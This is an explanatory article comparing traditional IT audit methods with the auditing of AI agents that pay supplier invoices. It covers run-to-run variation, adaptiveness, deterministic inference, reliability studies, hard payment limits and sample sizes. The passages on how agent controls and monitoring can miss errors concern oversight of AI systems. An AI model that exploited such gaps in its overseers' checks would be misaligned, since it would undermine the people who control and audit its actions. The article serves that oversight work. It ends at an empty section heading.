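# Auditing AI Agents Compared with Traditional IT Audit

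## What an IT audit does and how an AI agent differs from the software it examines

An IT audit is an independent examination of the computer systems an organisation relies on and the procedures that keep those systems accurate and secure. External auditors do one as part of the yearly audit of a company's accounts, since nearly every figure in them has passed through software. Internal and government auditors do similar work for other purposes, such as checking security or compliance with a law. Auditors examine controls, which are manual or automated procedures for preventing or detecting errors and unauthorised acts, and judge how reliable they are. They rarely check every transaction.

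Most IT audit methods were developed for rule-based systems, in which every action follows from logic that people wrote in advance. An AI agent, by contrast, is a system that uses an AI model to choose its own steps toward a goal and carries them out through software tools.

### Controls

Take a company that receives 40,000 supplier invoices a year. Before the accounts-payable department pays one, somebody or something has to compare it with the purchase order and with the warehouse's receipt for the goods. Accountants call this comparison a three-way match. Because it works inside one business process, it is an application control. In the manual version a clerk compares the three documents and initials the invoice. In the automated version the accounting software makes the comparison and blocks the payment if the documents disagree. (Some manuals keep "application control" for the automated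 version only.)

IT general controls cover access, program changes, development and operations across many systems at once. One such control stops a programmer from putting a change to the payment program into live use until a colleague has tested and approved it. The automated match depends on these controls because, if anyone could edit the program at any time, a successful test in March would not show that the match still worked in April. KPMG's handbook *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025) describes general IT controls as supporting the continued effective operation of automated controls. Under AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 315* (2021), the Australian standard on assessing risk, a highly integrated application with complex security options needs more general controls than a legacy one.

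### The steps of an audit

Two American documents describe the work in detail. *AS 2201* is the standard for auditing internal control at listed companies, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates those companies' auditors. *FISCAM* (2026) is the manual for auditing information systems that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes with the federal inspectors general. The two documents use slightly different terms but follow nearly the same order of work.

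Under AS 2201, the auditor first sets the scope by starting from the financial statements, identifying the accounts that could contain a material error (one large enough to matter to a reader), and tracing them back to the processes and systems that feed them. The scope almost always includes accounts payable but not the canteen's booking system. To understand a process, the auditor often does a walkthrough, for example by following a single invoice from arrival to the ledger with the same documents and software staff use.

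The auditor then assesses risk by working out what could go wrong at each point, such as a duplicate invoice, an invented supplier or a price above the agreed one. The auditor uses this assessment to choose which controls to test and how much evidence each one needs, with riskier controls needing more. One risk factor the PCAOB lists is whether a control relies on an individual or is automated. The PCAOB expects an automated control to carry less risk if the general controls around it are effective.

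The test of design examines whether a control would catch the error it is meant to catch if everyone followed it exactly. A three-way match that ignores the unit price has a design flaw, even if the software always applies it correctly. GAO adds a separate check of implementation, which examines whether the control exists and the organisation has put it into operation.

Then the auditor tests operating effectiveness, meaning whether the control worked as designed over a period. The PCAOB ranks four testing methods by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from weakest to strongest: asking staff (which is never sufficient alone), watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control.

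Manual and automated controls part ways at this point. For the clerk, the auditor draws a sample of invoices from across the year and repeats the comparison on each. For the software there is a much shorter route. Suppose the coded rule pays an invoice when four conditions hold:

- the supplier is the one on the order;
- the unit price is within 2 percent of the order;
- the quantity does not exceed the quantity received;
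- the invoice number is new.

The auditor reads the configuration and submits five test invoices, one that meets all four conditions and four that each break a different one. Those five results can be enough evidence for all 40,000 invoices, because a program that handled a case correctly once will do so again until someone changes it. In later years the auditor may reuse these results after verifying that nothing has changed, a practice called benchmarking.

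The auditor then evaluates the deficiencies in any controls that failed. AS 2201 separates deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation, and grades both by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error and how large that error could be. The grade does not depend on whether the controls have actually missed one. A control can show some deviations and still count as effective, and a second control can compensate for a weak one if it is precise enough to catch a material error. A deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement is a material weakness.

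Finally, the auditor gives an opinion, which must be adverse if there is even one material weakness. Otherwise, the auditor states that the company maintained effective internal control, in all material respects, as of a given date. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. The PCAOB requires the auditor to test the controls directly, rather than infer that they work because the accounts contained no errors.

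### What an AI agent consists of

Suppose the company gives the same work to an AI agent. The agent reads the 40,000 invoices, matches them to orders and receipts, and pays those of up to 10,000 euros without approval. A manager has to approve larger payments.

The agent is built around a model, usually a large language model that the company rents from a supplier. On its own, the model only turns text into other text. The instructions describe the task and the company's payment policy in ordinary language. The tools are software functions the model can call, such as looking up an order, emailing a supplier or releasing a payment. The memory holds notes from earlier work, such as the fact that a certain haulier bills fuel separately. The permissions determine which of the model's calls the company's systems will accept.

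These parts run in a loop. When an invoice arrives, the surrounding software sends the model the invoice's text, the instructions and any relevant notes. The model produces a request to look up the order, and the software runs the lookup and returns the result. The model then produces another request, and the loop continues until the agent has paid the invoice or passed it to a person. Nobody wrote the sequence of steps in advance, and the agent may follow different steps for two similar invoices.

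An auditor therefore has to examine more than the model. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper on financial controls from the consultancy Uniqus, treats the whole workflow as the unit of control, including prompts, data, tools, permissions and human review. Here, "deployment" means one agent as installed, with its model version, instructions, tools, permissions, data sources and environment.

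How reliably a restriction holds depends on where it is set. The model will probably comply most of the time with a 10,000-euro limit written in its instructions. If the limit is instead a setting in the payment system, the system rejects any larger payment regardless of what the model writes, and the auditor can test that rejection like any other automated control.

### The agent beside the coded rule

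When all three documents agree, the agent and the coded rule should reach the same result, but they handle exceptions differently. If the invoiced price is 3 percent above the order, the rule can only stop the payment and send the invoice to a clerk. The agent may search the correspondence, find that the buyer accepted a surcharge, and pay. KPMG likewise distinguishes conventional automation, which handles exceptions by predefined rules or routes them to people, from AI, which may resolve them without human involvement.

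This limits an otherwise attractive test, which is to compare the agent with a reference. *Statement 26*, part of the Australian government's guidance on testing AI, suggests references such as manual processing or robotic process automation. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes an external audit firm that re-performs a procurement agent's matching with another vendor's model and a rule engine. The coded rule is a good, inexpensive check on clean invoices, but it only refers exceptions to a clerk, and these are presumably a large part of why the company wanted an agent. Someone still has to look at those payments and judge whether the surcharge was real.

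### Three properties that people run together

Descriptions of agents tend to group several differences together. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), for example, contrasts traditional software with agents that "learn from context, adapt to new situations, and make decisions autonomously". An auditor needs to assess these properties separately, because each can occur without the others and disrupts a different part of the audit.

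**Run-to-run variation** means that the same system can produce different outputs or take different actions when given the same input again. It happens because a language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and the software draws from them. One different draw early on can lead the agent to act differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent can pass a set of tests on Monday and fail it on Tuesday although nothing about the agent has changed. A system can vary this way without learning or acting independently. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) describes generative AI drafting a note to the accounts about property and equipment, which an accountant verifies and a manager reviews. Two drafts from the same figures can differ even if the company never updates the model, and the company uses neither without a person's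 approval.

Tests of operating effectiveness are less reliable for an AI agent because its output can vary. Suppose an agent handles a certain kind of invoice correctly 95 times in 100. A single test will pass 95 percent of the time, but if 2,000 such invoices arrive in a year, the agent will mishandle about 100 of them. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes testing whether an agent passes with sufficient probability, rather than whether it passed once. Re-performance also needs more care, because an auditor who runs the agent again on an old invoice may get a different result. The auditor can still check the payment the agent actually made by redoing the match independently.

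**Adaptiveness** is change in a system's behaviour after deployment, through updates, stored memory, new data or further learning. KPMG's 2024 guide describes a machine-learning tool that reviews royalty statements and learns from an accountant's thumbs up or thumbs down which discrepancies need investigation. At any given moment such a tool can treat identical statements identically. Six months of feedback later it may treat them differently. If an accountant approves every payment anyway, the tool has adaptiveness without variation or autonomy. (In KPMG's version the tool also settles which discrepancies nobody follows up, so it has a little autonomy too.)

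Because an agent can adapt, the result of a test may not hold for the rest of the year. Auditors often test a control some months before the year-end and then check what has changed since. For the coded rule, they can consult the record of program changes. But a note about the haulier's fuel charges can alter how the invoice agent treats every later invoice from that haulier, without a programmer changing anything. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) calls for monitoring agents over time and deciding when their behaviour has diverged far enough to need a new assessment or audit.

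**Autonomy** is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving each action. Autonomy in software is much older than AI agents. Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that does repetitive clerical tasks by following a script, often through the same screens staff use. In one of KPMG's examples, an RPA bot reconciles a bank account, and no accountant reviews the result if the difference falls within a set threshold. The bot follows fixed rules and learns nothing, but within that threshold it is fully autonomous, as is a coded rule that releases payments by itself.

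An agent's autonomy affects risk assessment and the severity of deficiencies because it determines which checks could stop a mistake before money is paid. The invoice agent processes about 770 invoices a week, so a fault that lasted one week could affect up to 7.7 million euros if every invoice were at the 10,000-euro limit. In practice, most invoices would be far smaller. Lowering the limit to 1,000 euros would reduce that maximum by 90% without any change to the model. CFO Magazine describes how limits can also rise gradually. An agent first prepares journal entries, then posts the small ones, and then someone raises the threshold.

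The table places common kinds of system on the three scales. The entries describe typical installations, and a particular one may differ.

| System | Run-to-run variation | Adaptiveness | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded matching rule | None | Only when someone changes the program or its settings | High if it releases payments itself |
| RPA bot | None while the screens and files it uses stay the same | Only when someone edits the script | Low to high, depending on its thresholds |
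| Machine-learning model, fixed after training | Usually none | None until retraining, though accuracy may slip as new kinds of invoice arrive | Usually low, since it supplies a score for others to act on |
| Machine-learning model that keeps learning | Usually none at a given moment | High | Usually low |
| Accounts-payable agent | Present | Through model updates, new instructions and memory | High up to 10,000 euros, low above |

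The agent and the coded rule are equally autonomous, at least for small invoices. The agent is unusual because it scores on all three scales.

None of the scales measures whether an auditor can read the rules a system follows. Five test invoices were enough for the coded rule partly because it always gives the same result for the same invoice, but also because the auditor could read its four conditions and knew what to test. A trained model contains no such list of conditions, so even an equally consistent one can fail on a kind of invoice that the auditor never thought to try.

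### The dispute over how to audit agents

AS 2201 distinguishes controls that rely on an individual from automated controls, and agents do not fit neatly into either category. The PCAOB allows lighter testing of fully automated controls because they are generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure. An agent literally meets that condition, since no human performs the work, but its performance is uneven in a way that auditors used to associate with people.

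Practitioners have drawn three conclusions about auditing agents. Nirupam Samanta, writing in 2025 for ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, argued that agents break traditional audit models, chiefly because an agent can act, or even grant access, with no human approval for the auditor to trace. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* supports this view, arguing that agents upset the assumptions that people perform actions, systems enforce rules and auditors review logs. The accounting firm BDO sees less need for change. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the familiar general controls over access, program change, operations and development remain the right categories, but that auditors need to extend them to models, data pipelines, agents and the software that coordinates them. Others would start from the rules for staff. In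 Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Need Security Training*, Maneval advises companies to treat AI agents "like any other employees", with the same role-based access limits and even a background check. The title of Signify Insights' *Your AI Agents Are Employees Now. Audit Them Like It* applies the same idea to audit. For the invoice agent, this would mean sampling its decisions across the year, as the auditor does with a clerk's.

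The camps overlap. Samanta likens agents to human employees but also wants auditors to treat an agent's logic as code under version control, which is close to BDO's position. Uniqus considers the main internal-control framework sound, even though it lists four assumptions that agents call into question: that judgment has a human owner, that systems behave deterministically, that roles can keep duties separate, and that changes arrive in managed releases. GRC Report, a publication on governance, risk and compliance, objects to the comparison with staff and regards talk of "AI employees" as a way for companies to signal ambition. It says these companies are deploying software, and that each agent needs an accountable human owner.

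The sources disagree partly because they address different audit steps. Samanta's cases are about authorisation, Maneval's advice is about security, and BDO's claim is about the categories of general controls. BDO treats the reliability of the AI's output as a separate risk, so an auditor who accepts its claim would still have to work out how many of the agent's 40,000 matches to test.

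## Testing a control once and relying on it

Five test invoices can be enough to test the coded matching rule because each follows a branch of the program that every real invoice with the same features also follows. They are not a sample, which would estimate how often something goes wrong. The auditor has also read the configuration, so they would have seen any other branch, such as a list of suppliers exempt from the price check.

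Paragraphs B28 to B33 of AS 2201 set the rules for benchmarking, which carries such results forward into later years.

### The benchmarking rules in AS 2201

Benchmarking rests on the PCAOB's premise that entirely automated controls do not generally break down through human failure (B28). Rule-based software that is free from human failure also behaves consistently, but an agent can behave inconsistently even when no human has failed.

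Under B29, the auditor may skip last year's specific tests if the general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective and the auditor keeps testing them. The auditor must also verify that the control has not changed since the auditor last tested it (the baseline). For the coded rule, this can be as simple as comparing dates. If a programmer last edited the matching routine in February 2025 and the auditor tested it that March, the auditor can still rely on the five results.

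The company can put the agent's instructions, tools and permissions under the same kind of change control, but the supplier controls the model. A clean change record is also weaker evidence for an agent than for code. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 scored interviews by a deployed interviewing agent and the agent's change log. After they adjusted for differences between reviewers, the agent's measured reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August 2026 and moved materially between logged changes. Differences among the people interviewed may explain some of that movement, but an auditor who read only the change log would have missed it.

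Even with proof that nothing had changed, the auditor could not rely on the old test results. An agent that gets a certain kind of invoice right 95 percent of the time could have passed last year's single test and still get the next such invoice wrong. The 95 percent rate would still apply this year, but only while the mix of invoices stays roughly the same. Benchmarking might still work if the auditor first measured the agent's failure rate and used that as the baseline instead of a set of passed tests.

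**Related data (B30).** An automated control may also depend on files, tables and parameters outside the program. The PCAOB's example is an interest calculation that relies on a rate table. Similarly, the coded invoice rule relies on its 2 percent price tolerance. If someone changes that setting to 20 percent, the code and its compilation date stay the same, but the control lets through large overcharges.

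The agent's related data include its instructions, its memory and arguably the correspondence it searches. The agent writes some of this data itself. When it saves a note like the one about the haulier's fuel charges, it is in effect editing its own rate table.

**Purchased software (B32).** Benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software when changes are unlikely, for example because the vendor gives no access to the source code. If the customer cannot edit the program, it has probably stayed the same. A company that rents a hosted AI model cannot edit it either, but the supplier can, on its own servers and at a time of its choosing. (The same is true of other cloud software. Later sections discuss how to detect a supplier's updates.)

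Suppliers also withdraw models. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight models through one commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. An auditor who had set a baseline on one of those four could not have repeated the test on that service. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines is closer to the situation in B32.

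Paragraph B31 lists factors that make a control more or less suited to benchmarking. Paragraph B33 lists factors for deciding when to establish a new baseline. The PCAOB sets no fixed interval for doing so.

| Factor | Coded matching rule | Accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Match to a defined program (B31) | One routine in the accounting software | Partial, since results also depend on the model, instructions, notes and tool replies |
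| Stability (B31) | Usually few changes a year | Lower, since notes accumulate and suppliers replace models |
| Report of compilation dates (B31) | Usually available | Covers the surrounding software but not the model or the notes |
| IT control environment (B33) | Mostly the company's own | The supplier's matters too |
| Understanding of changes (B33) | The auditor can read the edited lines | A description of a model update may not reveal its effect on invoices |
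| Other related tests (B33) | For example, tests of the supplier file | The same, plus any reviews of the agent's decisions |
| Consequences of errors (B33) | Depend on what it can pay | Depend on what it can pay |
| Changed business conditions (B33) | The auditor can compare them with four written conditions | The auditor has no complete list of assumptions to compare them with |

The PCAOB's example of changed business conditions is a control that was designed for a file with only positive amounts and stops working once credits appear. The coded invoice rule has a similar weakness. A credit note for ten returned pallets has a quantity of minus ten, which does not exceed the quantity received, so the quantity condition lets it through. An auditor can predict this by reading the condition, but someone has to test an agent with credit notes to find out how it handles them.

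### Why a model varies even at temperature zero

Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of the next fragment of text. Even at zero, when the software always picks the most probable fragment and the answer should be the same every time, the same input often produces different answers in practice.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

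A language model performs billions of additions for each fragment. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why their order changes. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums in the way that is fastest for that batch size. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the invoice agent's answer can depend on how many other customers are using the model. An identical batch gives an identical result, so the lab rejects the common explanation that the variation comes from graphics chips finishing parallel calculations in an unpredictable order.

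These tiny differences are usually harmless, but they matter when two candidate fragments are almost equally probable. Rounding can then determine which one the model picks, and all the later text depends on that choice. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 fragments. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

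The developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, also put batch size first among the causes of varying answers in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The number and version of the chips also affect the answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, so a supplier that moves a model to newer hardware may alter its answers without changing the model. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because a rounding difference near the start can change all the working that follows.

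Deterministic inference, which means running a model so that the same input always produces the same output, was slow at first. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the lab's improved deterministic version. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request needing determinism could cut the output of a whole batch by 56 percent, and suggested that such slowdowns may be why people mostly used deterministic inference for debugging and verification. In August, *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74 percent for the same approach and proposed a more efficient one based on scheduling. By November, most of the slowdown was gone. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) achieved batch-independent results with 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay per fragment, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic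 modes.

An auditor should not treat a setting labelled "deterministic" as proof that a product is deterministic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, by comparing the model's raw numerical scores while varying how the server handled each request. Three of the four configurations matched perfectly with one small model, but all four produced mismatches in every category of test with another. A mismatch in the scores does not always change the text. The paper's own engine, for which it gives a formal proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

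### How much agents vary in practice

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models on two AI benchmarks, running each task five times. An AI benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, unrelated to benchmarking a control. GAIA has 165 tasks involving web research and file handling. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. They set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which do not offer the setting.

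Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the overall score is the average across all tasks. Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund, and the agent approves it in three runs out of five. Then p is 0.6, 2p − 1 is 0.2, and the score is 0.04. Four successes out of five give 0.36. Five out of five give 1, and so does zero out of five, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

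The formula can give different scores to agents with the same average accuracy. An agent that succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks every time scores 1, while an agent with a 60 percent chance of success on every task scores 0.04. Testing each task once would give the auditor an accurate list of the first agent's failures, but the second agent would fail a different set of tasks the following week.

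Outcome consistency was low across the models, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of new releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. From run to run, agents tended to choose the same types of action but in a different order. That is serious when the order is part of the control, as when an invoice agent uses all the right tools but releases the payment before checking the goods receipt.

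The agents handled failed tool calls and reformatted data well, but several models lost accuracy, especially on GAIA, when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. This undermines the practice of testing each condition once. The coded rule treats all invoices priced 3 percent too high as the same case. But if wording alone can change what an agent does, the auditor cannot assume that two invoices with the same figures but different covering emails are the same case.

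The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. The researchers note that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings companies use. Its newest models are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it does not cover later ones such as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

More capable models might solve the problem, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They repeated 39 tasks, which involved reproducing published scientific results, five times with agents built on five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The agents passed 93 percent of the time on average. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, though five agents are a small sample.

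Newer models still vary a good deal from run to run on harder work. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran 50 professional tasks five times with each of five agents and checked whether the score stayed in the same band (pass, partial or fail). It changed band on 18 percent of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 46 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then analysed five runs of each of 66 command-line tasks, this time including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Between 27 and 42 percent of tasks changed band, depending on the model. Of the 180 recorded passes, 68 did not hold across all five runs.

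These percentages are uncertain. In a separate round on the 87 tasks from which the team had drawn the 50, the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 25 percent instead of 46. The team also ran the benchmark's grading program, which is ordinary code, five times on the same saved outputs. For each of the 108 tasks in the set, it returned the same verdict all five times.

Simple yes-or-no judgments also vary between runs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents examined a dataset and decided whether it showed that investment returns were predictable. Two runs of the same agent on the same data disagreed 12, 15 or 20 percent of the time, depending on the model. A three-way match is easier than most of these tasks, so the invoice agent may well vary less.

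Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested models on work closer to a finance department's. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about the annual filings of three large banks, turning plain-language questions into database queries, and writing client summaries in a fixed format. They ran each model on each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, a total of 480 runs, and measured the share of identical outputs.

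| Model | Filings, temperature 0 | Filings, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 | Client summaries, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 25% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Consistency depended heavily on the type of task. Database queries stayed identical even at temperature 0.2 in every model except GPT-OSS-120B, while answers about the filings drifted in every model. An invoice agent does both kinds of work, since it looks up orders and interprets emails.

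Khatchadourian and Franco's data do not establish that large models are inherently less repeatable, the reason they give for concluding that companies should use small models for regulated work. Thinking Machines Lab made a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B fully repeatable by changing only the arithmetic. When Sarkar asked models to extract the structure of a written prompt, GPT-OSS-120B was again much less repeatable than the 20-billion-parameter version, but the larger of two Mistral models was slightly more repeatable than the smaller one, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-OSS-120B's poor repeatability may be specific to that model or result from how providers run it.

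The perfect scores are also uncertain, since 100 percent in only 16 runs is compatible with a true rate as low as 80.6 percent. But the test is strict because it counts two answers that differ by one comma as different, even if both would lead the company to pay the same invoice.

### Why identical output is not enough

If the supplier offers a reliable deterministic mode and the company switches it on, anyone with the complete saved input can re-run an old decision and get the same result. This makes re-performance straightforward again for the auditor.

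The agent can still be wrong in the same way every time. It might accept a surcharge whenever the supplier's email claims that the buyer agreed to it. Sixteen runs on such an invoice would then produce sixteen identical wrong payments. In AS 2201's terms, this resembles a deficiency in design more than one in operation. Qin and colleagues state that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still give the wrong output. Khatchadourian and Franco say they measured repeatability, not correctness. Sarkar compared the models' answers with known correct ones and found that the ranking by repeatability did not match the ranking by accuracy.

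Consistent errors also add up faster. If the agent overpays 50 euros on each of 2,000 haulier invoices, the company loses 100,000 euros. If it makes the same mistake at random on 5 percent of them, the company loses about 5,000 euros. The consistent error is much easier to find, though, because an auditor could detect it by checking any one of those invoices.

With a deterministic agent, the auditor would no longer need to run the same invoice repeatedly, but would still have to test many different invoices instead of a short list. Determinism guarantees the same output only for identical prompts, and real invoices differ in number, date, amount and wording.

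### Fixed limits around the agent

The company can also enforce the 10,000-euro limit outside the model, in the bank interface, the software that sends payments to the bank. The auditor can then test the limit once. A payment of 10,000.00 euros should go through. A payment of 10,000.01 euros should fail without a manager's approval and succeed with it. The auditor also checks who can change the limit and confirms that the agent cannot.

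In later years, the auditor can benchmark this control under B28 to B33, which include a warning about changed business conditions. For example, if the company starts paying some suppliers in pounds and the interface ignores the currency, a payment of 10,000 pounds will pass even though it is worth more than 10,000 euros.

Many of the agent's possible mistakes fall within the limit:

| Mistake by the agent | Does the 10,000-euro limit stop it? | A fixed rule that would help |
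|---|---|---|
| Pays 84,000 euros on an invoice for 8,400 | Yes | None needed |
| Pays 8,400 euros on an invoice for 840 | No | Compare the payment with the order |
| Pays the same 6,000-euro invoice twice | No | Reject repeated invoice numbers |
| Splits an 18,000-euro invoice into two payments of 9,000 | No | Cap the total paid per invoice |
| Sends 5,000 euros to a fraudster's account | No | Pay only accounts on an approved list |
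| Pays a 3 percent surcharge that nobody agreed to | No | Block all surcharges, including genuine ones |

The airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues suggest that errors of this kind are common. Wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent violation for every model, and most violations overall were of low or moderate severity. A limit on individual payments would probably have let many of them through.

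A limit on individual payments also does little to reduce losses from repeated errors. At about 770 invoices a week, the maximum loss is still 7.7 million euros. The company could add a weekly cap of 400,000 euros on the agent's total payments, which the auditor can also test once. The cap would reduce the maximum loss by about 95 percent. If the average invoice is 400 euros, normal payments come to about 308,000 euros a week and stay under the cap.

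A fixed rule that blocks every surcharge removes the judgment the company wanted from an agent. The company could instead use the coded rule to pay every invoice that meets its four conditions and give the agent only the exceptions. The auditor would then test the coded rule and the limits once. If 3,000 of the 40,000 invoices were exceptions, the auditor would still need to test the agent's decisions on those 3,000 repeatedly, because one correct decision on a surcharge is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

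## How many tests a varying system needs

Clerks get some invoices wrong too, so auditors already have a method for testing controls that sometimes fail, called attribute sampling. They re-check a random sample of a clerk's invoices and count the deviations, meaning the cases where the clerk did not perform the control as designed. From that count they estimate how high the failure rate could be across the whole year.

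### How auditors sample a manual control

In its *Financial Audit Manual*, GAO (2026) has the auditor settle a few numbers before drawing the sample. The tolerable deviation rate is the highest failure rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control. The confidence level is the chance that the test will expose a control that fails at that rate. The auditor also estimates how many deviations to expect, because a sample that leaves room for one or two has to be larger. GAO's table is for controls that operate more often than weekly, with more than 5,000 items in the population and 90 percent confidence:

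| Sample size | Deviations accepted at a 5% tolerable rate | Deviations accepted at a 10% tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 1 |
| 78 | 1 | 4 |
| 105 | 2 | 6 |
| 132 | 3 | 8 |
| 158 | 4 | 10 |

An auditor who expects no deviations tests 45 invoices. GAO generally accepts 90 percent confidence because the auditor also learns about the control in other ways, such as walkthroughs and direct checks of the payments.

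If one of the 45 invoices shows a deviation, the control does not meet the 5 percent standard. An auditor who had planned to rely heavily on the control may then use the 10 percent column, but must rely on the control less and check more payments directly. With two deviations, the control counts as ineffective.

GAO also prohibits an auditor who finds one deviation in 45 invoices from testing another 33 in the hope of meeting the limit of one deviation in 78. Allowing this would let a control that fails 5 percent of the time pass in about 14 percent of audits instead of 10 percent.

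### The formula behind the table

If a control fails on 5 percent of invoices, the chance that one randomly chosen invoice is right is 0.95. The chance that n of them are all right is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. For 90 percent confidence, the auditor needs a sample large enough to push that chance down to 10 percent. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable rate),

rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 5 percent and 90 percent confidence, this is ln(0.10) / ln(0.95) = 44.9, which gives GAO's 45.

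| Tolerable rate | Confidence | Invoices to test, all without deviations | Wrong invoices a year at that rate, out of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 45 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 | 40 |

At 95 percent confidence, the sample size is always close to 3 divided by the tolerable rate, so cutting the tolerable rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many tests. For some compliance tests at this level, GAO uses 58 items instead of 59, which gives 94.9 percent confidence.

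The last column shows what a clean sample cannot rule out. An auditor who finds no errors in 45 invoices has no reason to think that 2,000 others are wrong, but cannot rule out a number just below that.

The formula assumes a large population. If the coded rule pays the clean invoices and the agent handles only the 3,000 exceptions, a 0.1 percent failure rate means three wrong decisions a year. The formula still gives 2,995 tests, nearly one for every exception. An exact calculation for a population of 3,000 gives about 1,900.

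Auditors who use small samples also reject many acceptable controls. An agent that gets 1 percent of invoices wrong is well within a 5 percent limit, yet it has only a 64 percent chance of processing 45 invoices without a deviation. Its chance of passing rises to 82 percent with 78 invoices and one permitted deviation, and to 91 percent with 105 invoices and two permitted deviations. Anyone who installs an agent should expect a few deviations, so the larger samples usually make more sense.

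### Why an agent fits neither pattern

For application controls, GAO lets the auditor observe "one or a few instances" if the general controls are sound. An agent's behavior varies too much for so few observations to be enough. It works better to sample the agent's decisions as an auditor would sample a clerk's, and a random sample of its actual payments gives a valid estimate of its overall failure rate. But an agent's mistakes follow a different pattern from a clerk's.

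GAO lists changes in key personnel, seasonal fluctuations in volume and human error as the causes of deviations. Mistakes from tiredness or haste tend to be spread across all kinds of invoice, but an agent can make the same mistake on every invoice of one kind. If it misreads all 200 of the year's credit notes, its overall failure rate is only 0.5 percent, and a random sample of 45 has an 80 percent chance of containing no credit notes.

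One remedy is to divide the population into groups and sample each one. GAO describes this for organisational units that perform the same control differently. For an agent, the useful groups are more likely to be types of invoice, such as credit notes, foreign currencies, surcharges and new suppliers. However, every group that needs its own conclusion needs its own sample, so ten groups at 45 tests each would require 450 tests, or somewhat fewer if some groups are small.

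A single deviation by an agent also means more than one by a clerk. GAO requires the auditor to investigate the nature and cause of every deviation. A clerk may have been busy that afternoon, but when an agent deviates, the auditor should suspect that similar invoices went wrong too, and pull all of them.

Updates cause a separate problem. Suppose the agent mishandles 0.5 percent of invoices until the end of November, when the supplier replaces the model, and 10 percent in December. The average for the year is about 1.3 percent. A sample of 45 spread over the year would include about four December invoices and have a 56 percent chance of showing no deviation. But an opinion on internal control under AS 2201 applies as of a date, usually the year-end, when the agent is mishandling 10 percent of invoices.

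GAO's manual covers controls that change during the year. The auditor generally tests both the new control and the one it replaced, and can find a control effective for eleven months and ineffective for the twelfth. The auditor could likewise treat each version of the agent as a separate control. A sample of 45 from December alone would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing the fault. But if the agent had a new version every month, the auditor would need 12 samples, or about 540 tests, and would have to know when each version started.

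### More invoices or more runs

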